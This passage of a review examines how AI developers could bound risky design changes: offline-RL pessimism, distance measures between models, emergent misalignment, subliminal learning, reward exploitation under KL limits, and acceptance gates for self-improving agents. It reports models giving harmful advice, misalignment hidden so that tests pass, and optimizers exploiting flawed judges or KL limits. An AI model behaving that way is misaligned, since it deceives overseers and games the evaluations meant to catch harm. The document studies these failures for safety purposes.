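Unconstrained learning nearly always fails. It does best on data from random actions, probably because they cover more of the possibilities. The penalty matters most when data are scarce. With 1% of the recorded play of the game Q*bert, conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 14,012 and the best method without a penalty scored 384. With 10% of the data, the scores were 13,856 and 8,624, and a method without a penalty scored slightly higher than CQL on two of the five games.

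Kumar and colleagues also compared each method's predicted value with the value its policy actually achieved. On one Hopper record, CQL's prediction was too low by 7. A common precaution is to train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates. The lowest estimate was too high by 26 trillion with two networks and by 885,000 with 20. The networks had learned from the same data and made the same kind of mistake. A developer who asks several similar models whether an untested design is safe, and takes the most cautious answer, could have the same problem.

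### What newer methods changed

Researchers have since obtained much higher scores, partly by restricting actions again instead of penalizing value estimates. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) keeps the policy close to recorded actions and drops the earlier version's penalty on value estimates because it had made little difference. The method averages 74.8 on ten groups of simulated movement, manipulation and puzzle tasks, compared with 52.3 for the next best method and 2.8 for plain imitation.

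The method still depends on staying close to the data. When Tarasov and Katzschmann removed the terms that pull the policy's actions directly toward recorded ones, the average score on six tasks fell from 63.7 to 7.4. Retuning the remaining closeness term raised it only to 18.7. The method also keeps some pessimism, since it ranks actions by the lowest of four estimates. That seems to work when the actions are already close to recorded ones.

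The researchers chose the method's settings by testing about 600 versions in a simulator. The method learned only from recorded data, but deciding how close it should stay to that data required trials. A developer trying to prevent a harm that can't be tested has no simulator for such trials.

Too much pessimism is also a problem, and Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce it in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses rewards from several consecutive recorded steps, while CQL uses the reward from one step and relies on an estimate for the rest. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the policy that produced the recorded data, and it beats the single-step methods on D4RL.

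Conservative methods still depend on the recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes that no algorithm can reliably infer the consequences of actions completely absent from the data without additional assumptions. It also warns that offline training doesn't make a policy safe to deploy.

### What pessimism guarantees

Jin and colleagues worked out how much a pessimistic choice can lose compared with the best option. Let Γ be an option's uncertainty, a margin wide enough that the true value lies within Γ of the estimate. The pessimistic rule picks the option with the highest lower bound, which is the estimate minus Γ. The chosen option's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most 2Γ below its true value, so the loss is at most twice the best option's uncertainty.

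In the example with three designs, A is the best and has an uncertainty of 0.04, so the loss can't exceed 0.08. If C were the best, the limit would be 1.9, which is uninformative because scores run from 0 to 1 and the loss could never exceed 1 anyway.

For decisions over many steps, the limit is twice the total uncertainty along the path that the best policy would take. Uncertainty about other paths doesn't affect it, so adding a thousand untested bad designs to the list doesn't change the guarantee. But a developer who picks the design with the highest estimate would have a thousand more chances to choose a bad one because its estimate was too high.

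The guarantee depends on how well the record covers the best path. For problems with a certain linear structure, Jin and colleagues show that if the recorded attempts cover that path, the limit shrinks with the square root of their number, so four times the data halves it. They also prove that no other method can do much better from the same record. A better algorithm therefore won't recover good options that the record never covers.

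Two conditions are hard to meet for AI designs. Γ has to be large enough for every option at once, and a common substitute can fail badly, as the error of 26 trillion shows. The record also has to come from the environment in which the policy will act. A record of how models behaved with last year's users and tools may not meet that condition.

### Searching for a design

Choosing a design is a one-step version of offline reinforcement learning, with the design as the action and its score as the reward. A simple approach is to train a network on recorded designs to predict their scores, then repeatedly adjust a design to raise its predicted score. The search soon reaches designs unlike any in the record, for which the network wrongly predicts high scores.

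Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, adapted CQL to this setting. During training, they start from recorded designs and follow the network's predictions uphill for 50 steps. They then lower the predictions for the designs they reach and raise those for the recorded designs. The final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best recorded design, so it stays roughly where training has corrected the network. If α is too large, the search can't leave the recorded designs.

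They prove that, for a large enough α, the predictions for designs found this way are on average no higher than the true scores. The proof, like SafeOpt's, assumes that the true score changes smoothly from one design to the next.

The evidence comes from Design-Bench, a set of design problems with recorded data (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022). One problem is to choose 60 measurements of a four-legged robot, called Ant, so that it runs fast. The best recorded design scores 0.565. The plain search started from the 128 best recorded designs and made them so much worse that its best result scored 0.293. The conservative model reached 0.944.

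The benchmark's makers acknowledge that staying very close to the data isn't a full solution either, because a better design usually has to differ from the recorded ones. A search can improve on the recorded designs when the score is a sum of separate contributions. If one recorded robot has the best legs and another has the best body, combining them may produce a robot better than both. It is less clear whether the contributions of an AI system's parts add up this way.

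The Design-Bench problem closest to AI design is a search for an image-recognition network with 32 layers, where the designer picks a filter size and an activation function for each layer. The record holds 1,771 networks:

| Method | Score of its best design |
| --- | --- |
| Best network in the record | 0.436 |
| Plain search on a predictor | 0.433 |
| Conservative model | 0.459 |
| Bayesian optimization on a predictor | 1.079 |
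| REINFORCE, a reward-driven search | −1.895 |

The conservative model avoided terrible results but improved very little. Bayesian optimization found much better networks from the same record, while REINFORCE did terribly. So being pessimistic meant missing most of the available gain, on a problem where anyone could have trained a proposed network and checked its accuracy.

The scoring also favours risk. Each method proposes 128 designs and is judged by the true score of the best one, so a method that proposes 127 useless designs and one excellent one scores highly. That makes sense for someone who can test all 128 and discard the failures, but if a single bad design could do serious harm, the worst proposal matters more.

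### Criticism of the benchmark

The conservative models' main result was an average of 0.985 over seven problems, against 0.852 for the next best method. Much of this came from their score of 2.056 on one problem, a controller for Hopper. *Guided Trajectory Generation with Diffusion Models for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2024) calls Design-Bench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but excludes Hopper because Hopper's scoring gives inconsistent results. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) attributes the inconsistency to a bug.

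On the other six problems, the published scores average 0.81 for conservative models and 0.79 for CbAS, an older method that uses a generative model to keep its proposals near the data. The plain search that averages several predictors gets 0.73. On this evidence, staying near the data still helps, but lowering the predictions is hardly better than restricting the proposals.

Researchers have dropped other problems too. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* leaves out a drug problem because nearly all methods tie on it, and the network search because checking the results takes too much computation. *Diversity By Design* (2025) excludes Ant, citing trouble reproducing it. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) keeps Ant but uses only four of the original eight problems. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review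 of the field, lists the design of machine-learning models as one of four categories of task, yet the most relevant Design-Bench problem, the network search, is no longer commonly used because of the computation it requires.

A deeper criticism is that the scores used to compare these methods may be unreliable. Nobody can synthesize every proposed protein or stretch of DNA, so for some problems a trained network supplies the "true" score. In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) examined two such problems from the conservative-models paper. On the protein problem, they retrained the scoring network five times with different random seeds, and three different methods ranked first across the five versions. On the DNA problem, the network gave scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences made of a single repeated letter, although the highest real score in the data is 0.73.

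One method, BootGen, came first on the DNA problem under all five judges, but fewer than 30% of its sequences passed basic checks of biological plausibility, compared with 65% for conservative models and over 90% for CbAS. Surana and colleagues conclude that BootGen was exploiting the judge's errors on unfamiliar sequences. All five judges apparently shared these errors. A research agent could exploit a safety test in the same way if the test uses a trained model to grade unfamiliar designs.

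### A lab's record of past training runs

An AI developer already has a similar record of past designs, their scores and their safety results. The developer could apply BCQ's approach by allowing only changes that resemble recorded ones, which is similar to using a trust region. With CQL's approach, the developer would allow any change but lower its predicted score where data are scarce.

For safety, the penalty has to apply to a separate safety score with its own threshold, because a large enough predicted gain in performance can outweigh a penalty on an overall score. Suppose the threshold is 0.90. A nearby design has a predicted safety score of 0.97 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and a distant one has 0.99 with an uncertainty of 0.15. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 0.96 and 0.84, so only the nearby design qualifies, however well the distant one might perform.

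The record will also be uneven. He and colleagues found that agents preferred optimizer edits, so a lab that uses such agents will have plenty of data on learning rates and little on, say, new attention mechanisms. Pessimism would then favour still more changes to learning rates because earlier agents happened to try them, which is weak evidence about which changes are dangerous.

How well the analogy with offline learning holds depends on which consequence the developer has in mind:

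| Consequence of a change | When the developer can observe it | Reasonable approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of a small model | After a five-minute run | Try it |
| Training speed of a large model | After an expensive run | Predict from smaller runs, then check |
| Dangerous ability in a large model | After training, before release | Use a low estimate when deciding whether to train |
| Misuse by the public | After release | Use a low estimate when deciding whether to release |

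The analogy is weak for a small model's loss. The developer can collect new data, and a wrong prediction wastes only five minutes, so uncertain options are worth trying. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is the negative of the bonus that exploring agents add to uncertain options. A developer could add the same uncertainty estimate to an option's score when choosing quick experiments, and subtract it when predicting harms that no small experiment would reveal.

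The analogy is much stronger for harms that appear only at full scale or after deployment. The developer has to predict these harms, and may discover an overestimate of safety only after the damage is done. A single proposal can have some consequences that can be tested beforehand and others that must be predicted. For example, an agent can freely test a new attention mechanism in a small model, but the decision to use it in a very large one still depends on a prediction.

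The record is thinnest where pessimism is most needed. Design-Bench's records hold between about 1,000 and 50,000 designs, and no developer has nearly that many full-scale training runs. Few of those runs, if any, ended in the kind of disaster the developer wants to avoid, so a predictor has almost no examples of it to learn from. It can mark all unfamiliar designs as uncertain, but it can't distinguish the dangerous ones. Tarasov and Katzschmann also tuned the amount of pessimism by trial, which the developer can't do.

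Offline learning also assumes that the rewards in the record are correct. If a deployed design with an unnoticed flaw is recorded as safe, a pessimistic rule will keep new designs close to that flawed design.

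## Measuring how far one AI design is from another

SafeOpt's constant L depends on how distance between designs is defined, and a pessimistic developer also needs a distance to decide which designs are unfamiliar. Defining one is usually easy in robotics, where a controller has a handful of numerical settings and the user can subtract one set from another. An AI design also includes a training program, a large body of text and often an existing model to start from, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two such designs.

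### Six candidate measures

| Measure | Cost | Known before training? | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | Almost nothing | Yes | How much each line matters |
| Settings changed | Almost nothing, once someone has weighted them | Yes | What the training data contain |
| Training compute | A short calculation | Yes, roughly | What the compute goes towards |
| Change in weights | Subtracting two files | No | What the change does to behaviour |
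| KL divergence between outputs | Running both models on sample prompts | No | Rare behaviour, and anything the prompts don't bring out |
| Change in test scores | A full set of tests | No | Whatever has no test |

The easiest way to measure the distance between two designs is to count the lines that differ, as Xu's cap on harness edits did. But the count is a poor guide to effects, because renaming a variable can alter hundreds of lines without changing what the program does, and a one-line edit can switch it to a different file of training data.

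A count of settings, like the units in the earlier example, is at least based on choices that shape a model, but the number of units assigned to each kind of change is arbitrary.

Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Doubling a model's size five times multiplies the compute by 32 if the amount of text stays the same, and by 1,024 if the text grows in proportion. Developers know the training compute in advance, which is partly why some governments base regulatory thresholds on it. However, a model trained on poetry and one trained on virology papers can have the same training compute.

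Weights, outputs and test scores exist only after training. A developer can subtract one model's weights from another's if the two have the same architecture, but the difference can be a poor guide to how differently the models behave. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights a lot but doesn't change the behaviour at all. Small changes in weights can also have arbitrarily large effects on behaviour, as the forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* points out. Trust region policy optimization limits the change in outputs for this reason.

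To estimate the KL divergence, the developer has the new model answer a set of prompts and records the probability that each model gives to every token in the answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the formula, which is the average of the log of the new model's probability minus the log of the old model's. If the new model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the old one gives it 0.25, that token contributes 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Both models must split text into the same tokens, which models from different companies rarely do.

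KL divergence also isn't a true distance, because the divergence across two steps can be larger than the sum of the divergences for each step. Suppose model A takes a harmful action in one decision out of a million, model B in one out of 1,000, and model C in eight out of 1,000. If the models otherwise behave identically, B is 0.006 nats from A and C is 0.010 from B, but C is 0.064 from A, about four times the sum of the two steps.

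Test scores are closest to what the developer cares about, but they are noisy. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes research agents that retrained small models to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. An evaluator rejected any fix that significantly lowered a model's score on three ability tests of 200 to 300 questions each. With so few questions, it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ten winning fixes all passed, although scores for following instructions fell after every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many questions.

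### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a change that is small on some of these measures and large on others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

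Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on 5,400 legal questions with subtly harmful answers, then asked it eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. Another model classified 25.29% of the replies as misaligned, compared with 0.33% when the legal answers in the training data were sound.

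Everything a developer can easily measure before training places the harmless and harmful versions close together. The developer could turn one into the other by editing the single line of the training script that names the data file. The settings would stay the same, and the compute would differ only with the length of the answers. Sorting the data by topic would also show no difference, because both files contain legal advice.

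The change in weights can be small too. Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank determines how many numbers it contains. For a 4,000-by-4,000 table of weights, which has 16 million numbers, a rank-1 addition has 8,000 trainable numbers. Turner and colleagues (2025) and Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 additions in only a few layers, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

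A rank-1 addition can contain large numbers, so its rank alone doesn't show that the weights changed only a little. But Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model needs a smaller overall change in weights to become broadly misaligned than to misbehave only on the narrow task. A developer who chose between those two models by picking the smaller change would pick the broadly misaligned one.

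For larger models, the measured size of a change can depend greatly on the choice of test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misaligned rate from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on an honesty test fell only from 56.3% to 46.2%, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen a moderate decline.

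A single overall misalignment rate can hide what changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons. Models with nearly the same overall rate differed greatly in which kinds of misbehaviour they showed. Where the models were fine-tuned on the same prompts with sound answers, misalignment stayed near zero, so the harm came from the content of the answers, not from fine-tuning itself.

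The effect of fine-tuning on alignment may be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. A distance measure based on this activity could be computed before fine-tuning, although the developer would still have to know which questions to ask.

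### Subliminal learning

A careful reader could find the harmful answers in the legal data. But reading the data would not reveal a trait passed on through subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pass on a trait this way through data that appear unrelated to it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as wolves.
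2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with a rank-32 addition, the student mentioned them in 50.4%. A developer who inspected the numbers would not have expected this increase.

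Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on how many weights they trained. The wolf rate was 1.0% at rank 2, peaked at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead of a small addition, the effect disappeared. So a developer can't assume that training fewer weights changes behaviour less. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. When they removed the prompt the student had seen in training, its wolf rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. A developer who tested the student without that prompt would have missed most of the change.

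*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that subliminal learning doesn't appear when the teacher and student models come from different base models. The same training data can therefore be harmless for one model and not for another, so the distance measure should take into account which model wrote the data as well as its content. A research agent that trains a model on text from a closely related model is making a larger change than one would expect from reading the text.

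The signal is also concentrated. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students learn mostly from a small fraction of tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity, and removing that direction while the teacher wrote the data almost eliminated the transfer. A measure that averages over a whole dataset can easily miss such a small signal.

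Testing for the teacher's trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait instead.

### How well KL divergence tracks side effects

KL divergence has the best evidence behind it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a way to predict how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They began with a small network that could recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence from the original network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models that learned maths, science or tool use, it explained 71%. Neither the size of the weight change nor the number of weights that changed predicted forgetting consistently.

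Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence only on the new task, yet it predicted damage to other abilities. This helps developers, who can't list everything a model can do. Other researchers found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), where the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. Both studies also measured the loss of old abilities, whereas a developer using the strategy mainly worries about new and harmful behaviour.

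The experiments on emergent misalignment deal with harmful behaviour directly. Kaczér and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, and again with a penalty on the distance between the two models' internal activity:

| Harmful training data | Misaligned replies, no penalty | KL penalty | Internal-activity penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 3.64% |
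| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 26.75% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 20.21% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 24.42% |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the misalignment in every case, although it too applied only to the training data, not the test questions. The penalty on internal activity did almost nothing. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same for all four datasets.

One possible explanation is that the harmful change involves only a small part of a model's internal activity. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. The total change across all directions can therefore be small even when the few that matter change a lot.

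Limits on KL divergence also reduce subliminal learning. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, applied a strong KL penalty at the start of training and then gradually removed it. In experiments with number sequences, ordinary training raised the average probability of the teacher's favourite animal by 3.0 percentage points, and training with the penalty raised it by 0.2. When the students learned from worked maths problems, the increase was 3.3 points without the penalty and 0.9 with it, and the penalty barely reduced their gain in maths accuracy (from 23.0 points to 22.2). A penalty applied only late in training worked less well. The trait sometimes surged during training and then faded, so comparing only the first and last models could miss it.

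Penalising a model for moving away from its starting point can limit what it learns. Kaczér and colleagues tried to teach a model arithmetic in which symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings. It learned to solve 30% to 38% of the problems without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The penalty didn't hurt the model's learning when the task was answering questions in Faroese, a language it barely knew. The penalty seems to block learning mainly when the right answer contradicts what the model already does. Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing carefully chosen examples of good behaviour into the training data, without any limit on distance.

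### Evidence that similar designs behave alike

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are exceptions that researchers went looking for. AI designs usually behave predictably enough for developers to plan large training runs from small ones. To do this, developers use scaling laws, which are curves that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. For example, if the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 11%. Developers can also tune a learning rate on a narrow model and use it on a much wider one, if they follow the right rules for adjusting the starting weights and the step sizes.

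Chen and colleagues' study also offers evidence about safety. Their agents developed fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, spending about 30 minutes of training on each attempt. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading fix for each kind to a larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and all ten fixes still helped.

The largest step was from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion, built by a different company. The difference in size alone is 2.2 doublings, so in the crude units of the earlier example, this step would exceed a limit of two units even without counting the change of model family. Four of the ten comparisons were between models from different families. This suggests that a limit of two units would sometimes be stricter than necessary.

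Chen and colleagues ran the same training method again on the larger model, and the method carried over, but this doesn't show that the two models were similar in other ways. They had also picked each fix partly for its score on the test they then used on the larger model, and they didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A model with 14 billion parameters is small by current standards.

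Smooth averages can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. A network might memorize the products of short numbers and then, with a little more training, learn a general method of multiplication. Its accuracy on long numbers would jump, but its average loss would barely move because so little text contains long multiplication. When abrupt changes like this come from using a larger model, they have tended to need about ten times more compute, but some occur within a short stretch of a single training run. Scaling laws therefore support the strategy for properties that depend on many small contributions, but they are much weaker evidence about one dangerous skill.

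### Raising the KL limit step by step

In an online debate about deploying AI safely, one participant suggested that developers gradually increase the permitted KL divergence between a new model and one known to be safe, along with the amount of work the AI can do without close supervision. The participant argued that even if abilities sometimes appear abruptly, this is much safer than giving a new model a high-stakes task that no model has done before.

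The reply accepted that comparison but questioned whether the gradual route would be available in practice. It also objected that the KL limit may work against random errors but fail against an optimizer, because the danger can come from a small part of the model's behaviour. Every safe model might have an unsafe one within the permitted distance.

The step from model A to model B above shows how this could happen. Harmful actions become 1,000 times more common, yet the divergence is only 0.006 nats, less than the 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues allowed per update. A random change of that size would be unlikely to affect this one action so strongly. But if the harmful action raises the score, a search that keeps the highest-scoring changes will favour it, as when a research agent runs hundreds of experiments and keeps the best.

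In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when a KL limit fails against an optimizer. They assumed that a model's measured reward is its true usefulness plus an error. Whether the limit fails depends on how often very large errors occur. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls much more slowly than exponentially as they get larger.

Suppose that a model can raise its average reward by about one point in two ways. It can give an answer with a mistaken reward of 1,000 once in 1,000 times, or one with a mistaken reward of a million once in a million times. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such answers were in the original model:

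| Mistaken reward, t | KL cost if the original chance was 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000013 | 1.00 |

When the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty for exploiting them falls towards zero as they get more extreme. Kwa and colleagues proved that a model can then reach any average reward with almost no divergence from the original, while being no more useful. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, the KL penalty works, and relaxing it makes the model more useful.

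They tested two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers, and the scores looked light-tailed. Replacing 1% of answers with the highest-scoring text they could find would have required a divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They warn that errors in the scores probably aren't independent of usefulness, and that future rewards could be heavy-tailed.

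A developer can avoid this particular failure by using a score with an upper limit, such as the share of tests a design passes. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe a problem that arises even when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They consider a model that imitates trusted people and a second model that maximizes a reward while staying close to the imitator. Their argument has four steps:

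1. In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the trusted people would never take, so it gives them some probability.
2. The second model can make those actions common at a limited cost in KL divergence.
3. Strategies that earn close to the maximum reward are often simple to describe.
4. Careful imitators are especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

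Cohen and colleagues proved that, after an event that has never happened before, there is a strategy with nearly maximal reward and only a small total KL divergence from the imitator. The simpler the event is to describe, the smaller the divergence. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. The proof applies to an ideal imitator that nobody could build, so they also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral.

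One copy of Mixtral played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum. When the teacher was allowed to diverge from the original model by up to 20 nats over a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. It used much of that allowance early on to establish a mutual silence, and continuing the silence added almost no further divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this less consistently. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original teacher better than the 20-nat version 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat version 85% of the time.

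A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that occurs in one conversation out of 22,000 to become normal. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers go silent even that often, so the trained model was probably more than 10 nats from real human conversation, although it stayed within 10 nats of the imitation. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the divergence per token was lower. A developer should therefore limit the total divergence over a whole task rather than the average per token.

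This matters for the strategy because a tested design also only approximates something trustworthy. In untested situations it may already have some chance of behaving in ways nobody wants, and optimization can make that behaviour common. A contributor to the forum discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suspects that KL limits mostly keep a model's sentences natural and do little to restrain its long-term plans.

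The experiments on emergent misalignment don't contradict this, because the broader misbehaviour in them was a side effect of training the model to give bad advice on a narrow topic. Nothing was searching for harmful behaviour that would fit within the limit. KL limits have worked well against side effects, which helps a developer worried about accidents, but they are much less reliable if the optimization itself rewards the harmful behaviour.

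Changing to another output measure may not help. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to the same event. A limit of 0.01 would let a model shift 1% of its probability to whichever action earns the most reward, even if the trusted model would never take it. A finite KL limit at least rules out such actions. Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the trusted people and asks for help when those models differ. Nobody yet knows how to compute it efficiently.

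### Using several measures together

A developer can limit which experiments an agent may run by how much they change the code, settings and compute, then use KL divergence and test scores to limit which designs it may adopt. In the legal example, the harmful version would pass the first check but fail the second, provided the tests included questions unrelated to law. These checks are good enough for a small model, but the second comes too late for a very capable one.

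A developer can limit the average of the distance measures or limit each measure separately. Suppose a change uses 10% of the permitted distance on four measures and 200% on a fifth. The average is 48%, so a limit on the average would allow the change, while separate limits would block it. Separate limits are safer, but they block more harmless changes. If each of six limits wrongly blocks 5% of harmless changes and their errors are independent, together they block 26%.

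Combining measures also improves safety more when they fail in different cases. Measures based on lines of code and on settings both leave out the content of the training data, so using both adds little protection against a bad dataset. Adding a record of which model produced the data would help more, because none of the six measures includes that information. Developers could also track movement along internal directions they associate with harm, such as the ones behind emergent misalignment, but this works only for kinds of harm that someone has already studied.

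Some changes could pass every check. Domingues and colleagues point to earlier work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. If the developer's prompts never include those cues, the KL divergence and test scores can both look normal. A small edit to the data may also leave the code, settings and compute almost unchanged.

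## Testing each change, and the errors that build up over many

A proposal within the permitted distance still has to pass the acceptance gate. A common type, the greedy gate, keeps any change that scores higher than the current design on a fixed set of test questions. Greedy gates accept many changes that make a design worse, and when an agent runs 700 experiments in two days, each one could lead to this mistake.

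### Why a higher score can mislead

Suppose a design's true score, the share of questions it would answer correctly over an unlimited number of them, is 80%. Its measured score on a random sample of 200 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the developer tests the current design and a proposed one on separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is 4 points. A change with no effect will then score higher almost half the time, and a change that lowers the true score by 2 points will score higher about 30% of the time. With samples of 20,000 questions, the harmful change would almost never score higher, but the change with no effect still would about half the time.

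Even with a stricter test, most accepted changes can be mistakes if good changes are rare. Suppose only 20 of an agent's 700 proposals are improvements, and the test accepts all 20 along with 5% of the other 680. It would then accept 34 changes that don't help, so 63% of the accepted changes would be mistakes.

Using the same questions repeatedly adds another error. If an agent tries 1,000 useless variations of the 80% design on one set of 200 questions, the best of them will probably score about 88%, because it happens to suit those questions. Retested on the same set, it will still score 88% and look like progress, though fresh questions would expose the mistake. This probably helps explain why the gains inside He and colleagues' research loops were at least twice the gains on separate evaluations.

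### TRUST

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces a gate called TRUST that deals with both errors. The user sets a tolerance, the smallest loss that would make a change unacceptable, and an error budget, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that lose that much or more. The main experiments used a tolerance of 10 points and a budget of 30%.

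TRUST starts from the null hypothesis that the candidate is worse than the current version by at least the tolerance, and it accepts the candidate only if there is strong evidence against this. The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis, beginning with a stake of 1. Both versions answer the same question, and the result multiplies the stake. With a tolerance of 10 points and a tenth of the stake at risk each time, the multipliers are:

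- 1.122 if only the candidate is right
- 1.011 if both are right or both are wrong
- 0.9 if only the current version is right

If the candidate really is 10 points worse, the multiplier averages 1, so the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A candidate with 40 wins, 10 losses and 150 ties over 200 questions ends with a stake of about 184, which passes a threshold of 100. A candidate with 25 wins, 25 losses and 150 ties ends with about 7 and fails, although it looks as good as the current version.

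The error budget determines the threshold. Over 30 rounds, TRUST by default allocates one percentage point of the 30% budget to each round, which gives a threshold of 100 in the first. It then divides the threshold by one plus the number of changes it has already accepted, so after four acceptances the threshold is 20. The guarantee still holds at the lower threshold because it limits the proportion of accepted changes that are mistakes, and one mistake among five is a smaller share than one out of one. A language model can also allocate more of the budget to candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if its judgments are poor. In the one comparison that Gao and colleagues ran, letting the model do this raised the final score by about 1 point, which is within the noise.

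TRUST requires slightly more evidence when it draws a question it has used before. The user has to guess the size of this correction, because nobody has a way to estimate the right value from data. On one benchmark, the share of accepted updates that were not improvements fell from 23.33% with no correction to zero with a strong one.

Gao and colleagues tested the gate on agents that edited their own harnesses to do better at answering questions or writing code. They used three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. They compared TRUST with a greedy gate and with PACE, which limits the chance of a wrong acceptance in each round separately. These are the averages over the six combinations:

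| Gate | Gain in score (points) | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Real improvements accepted | Maximum drawdown (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.963 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 8% | 0.010 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.047 |

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier score to a later one during a run. TRUST nearly eliminated such falls, but it also rejected about six out of seven real improvements. Almost half of the greedy gate's acceptances were mistakes, yet it finished only 1.2 points behind because it also accepted many more good changes. Bad acceptances matter fairly little if only the final score counts, since later gains can make up for them, but those gains can't undo harm that a bad design has already done.

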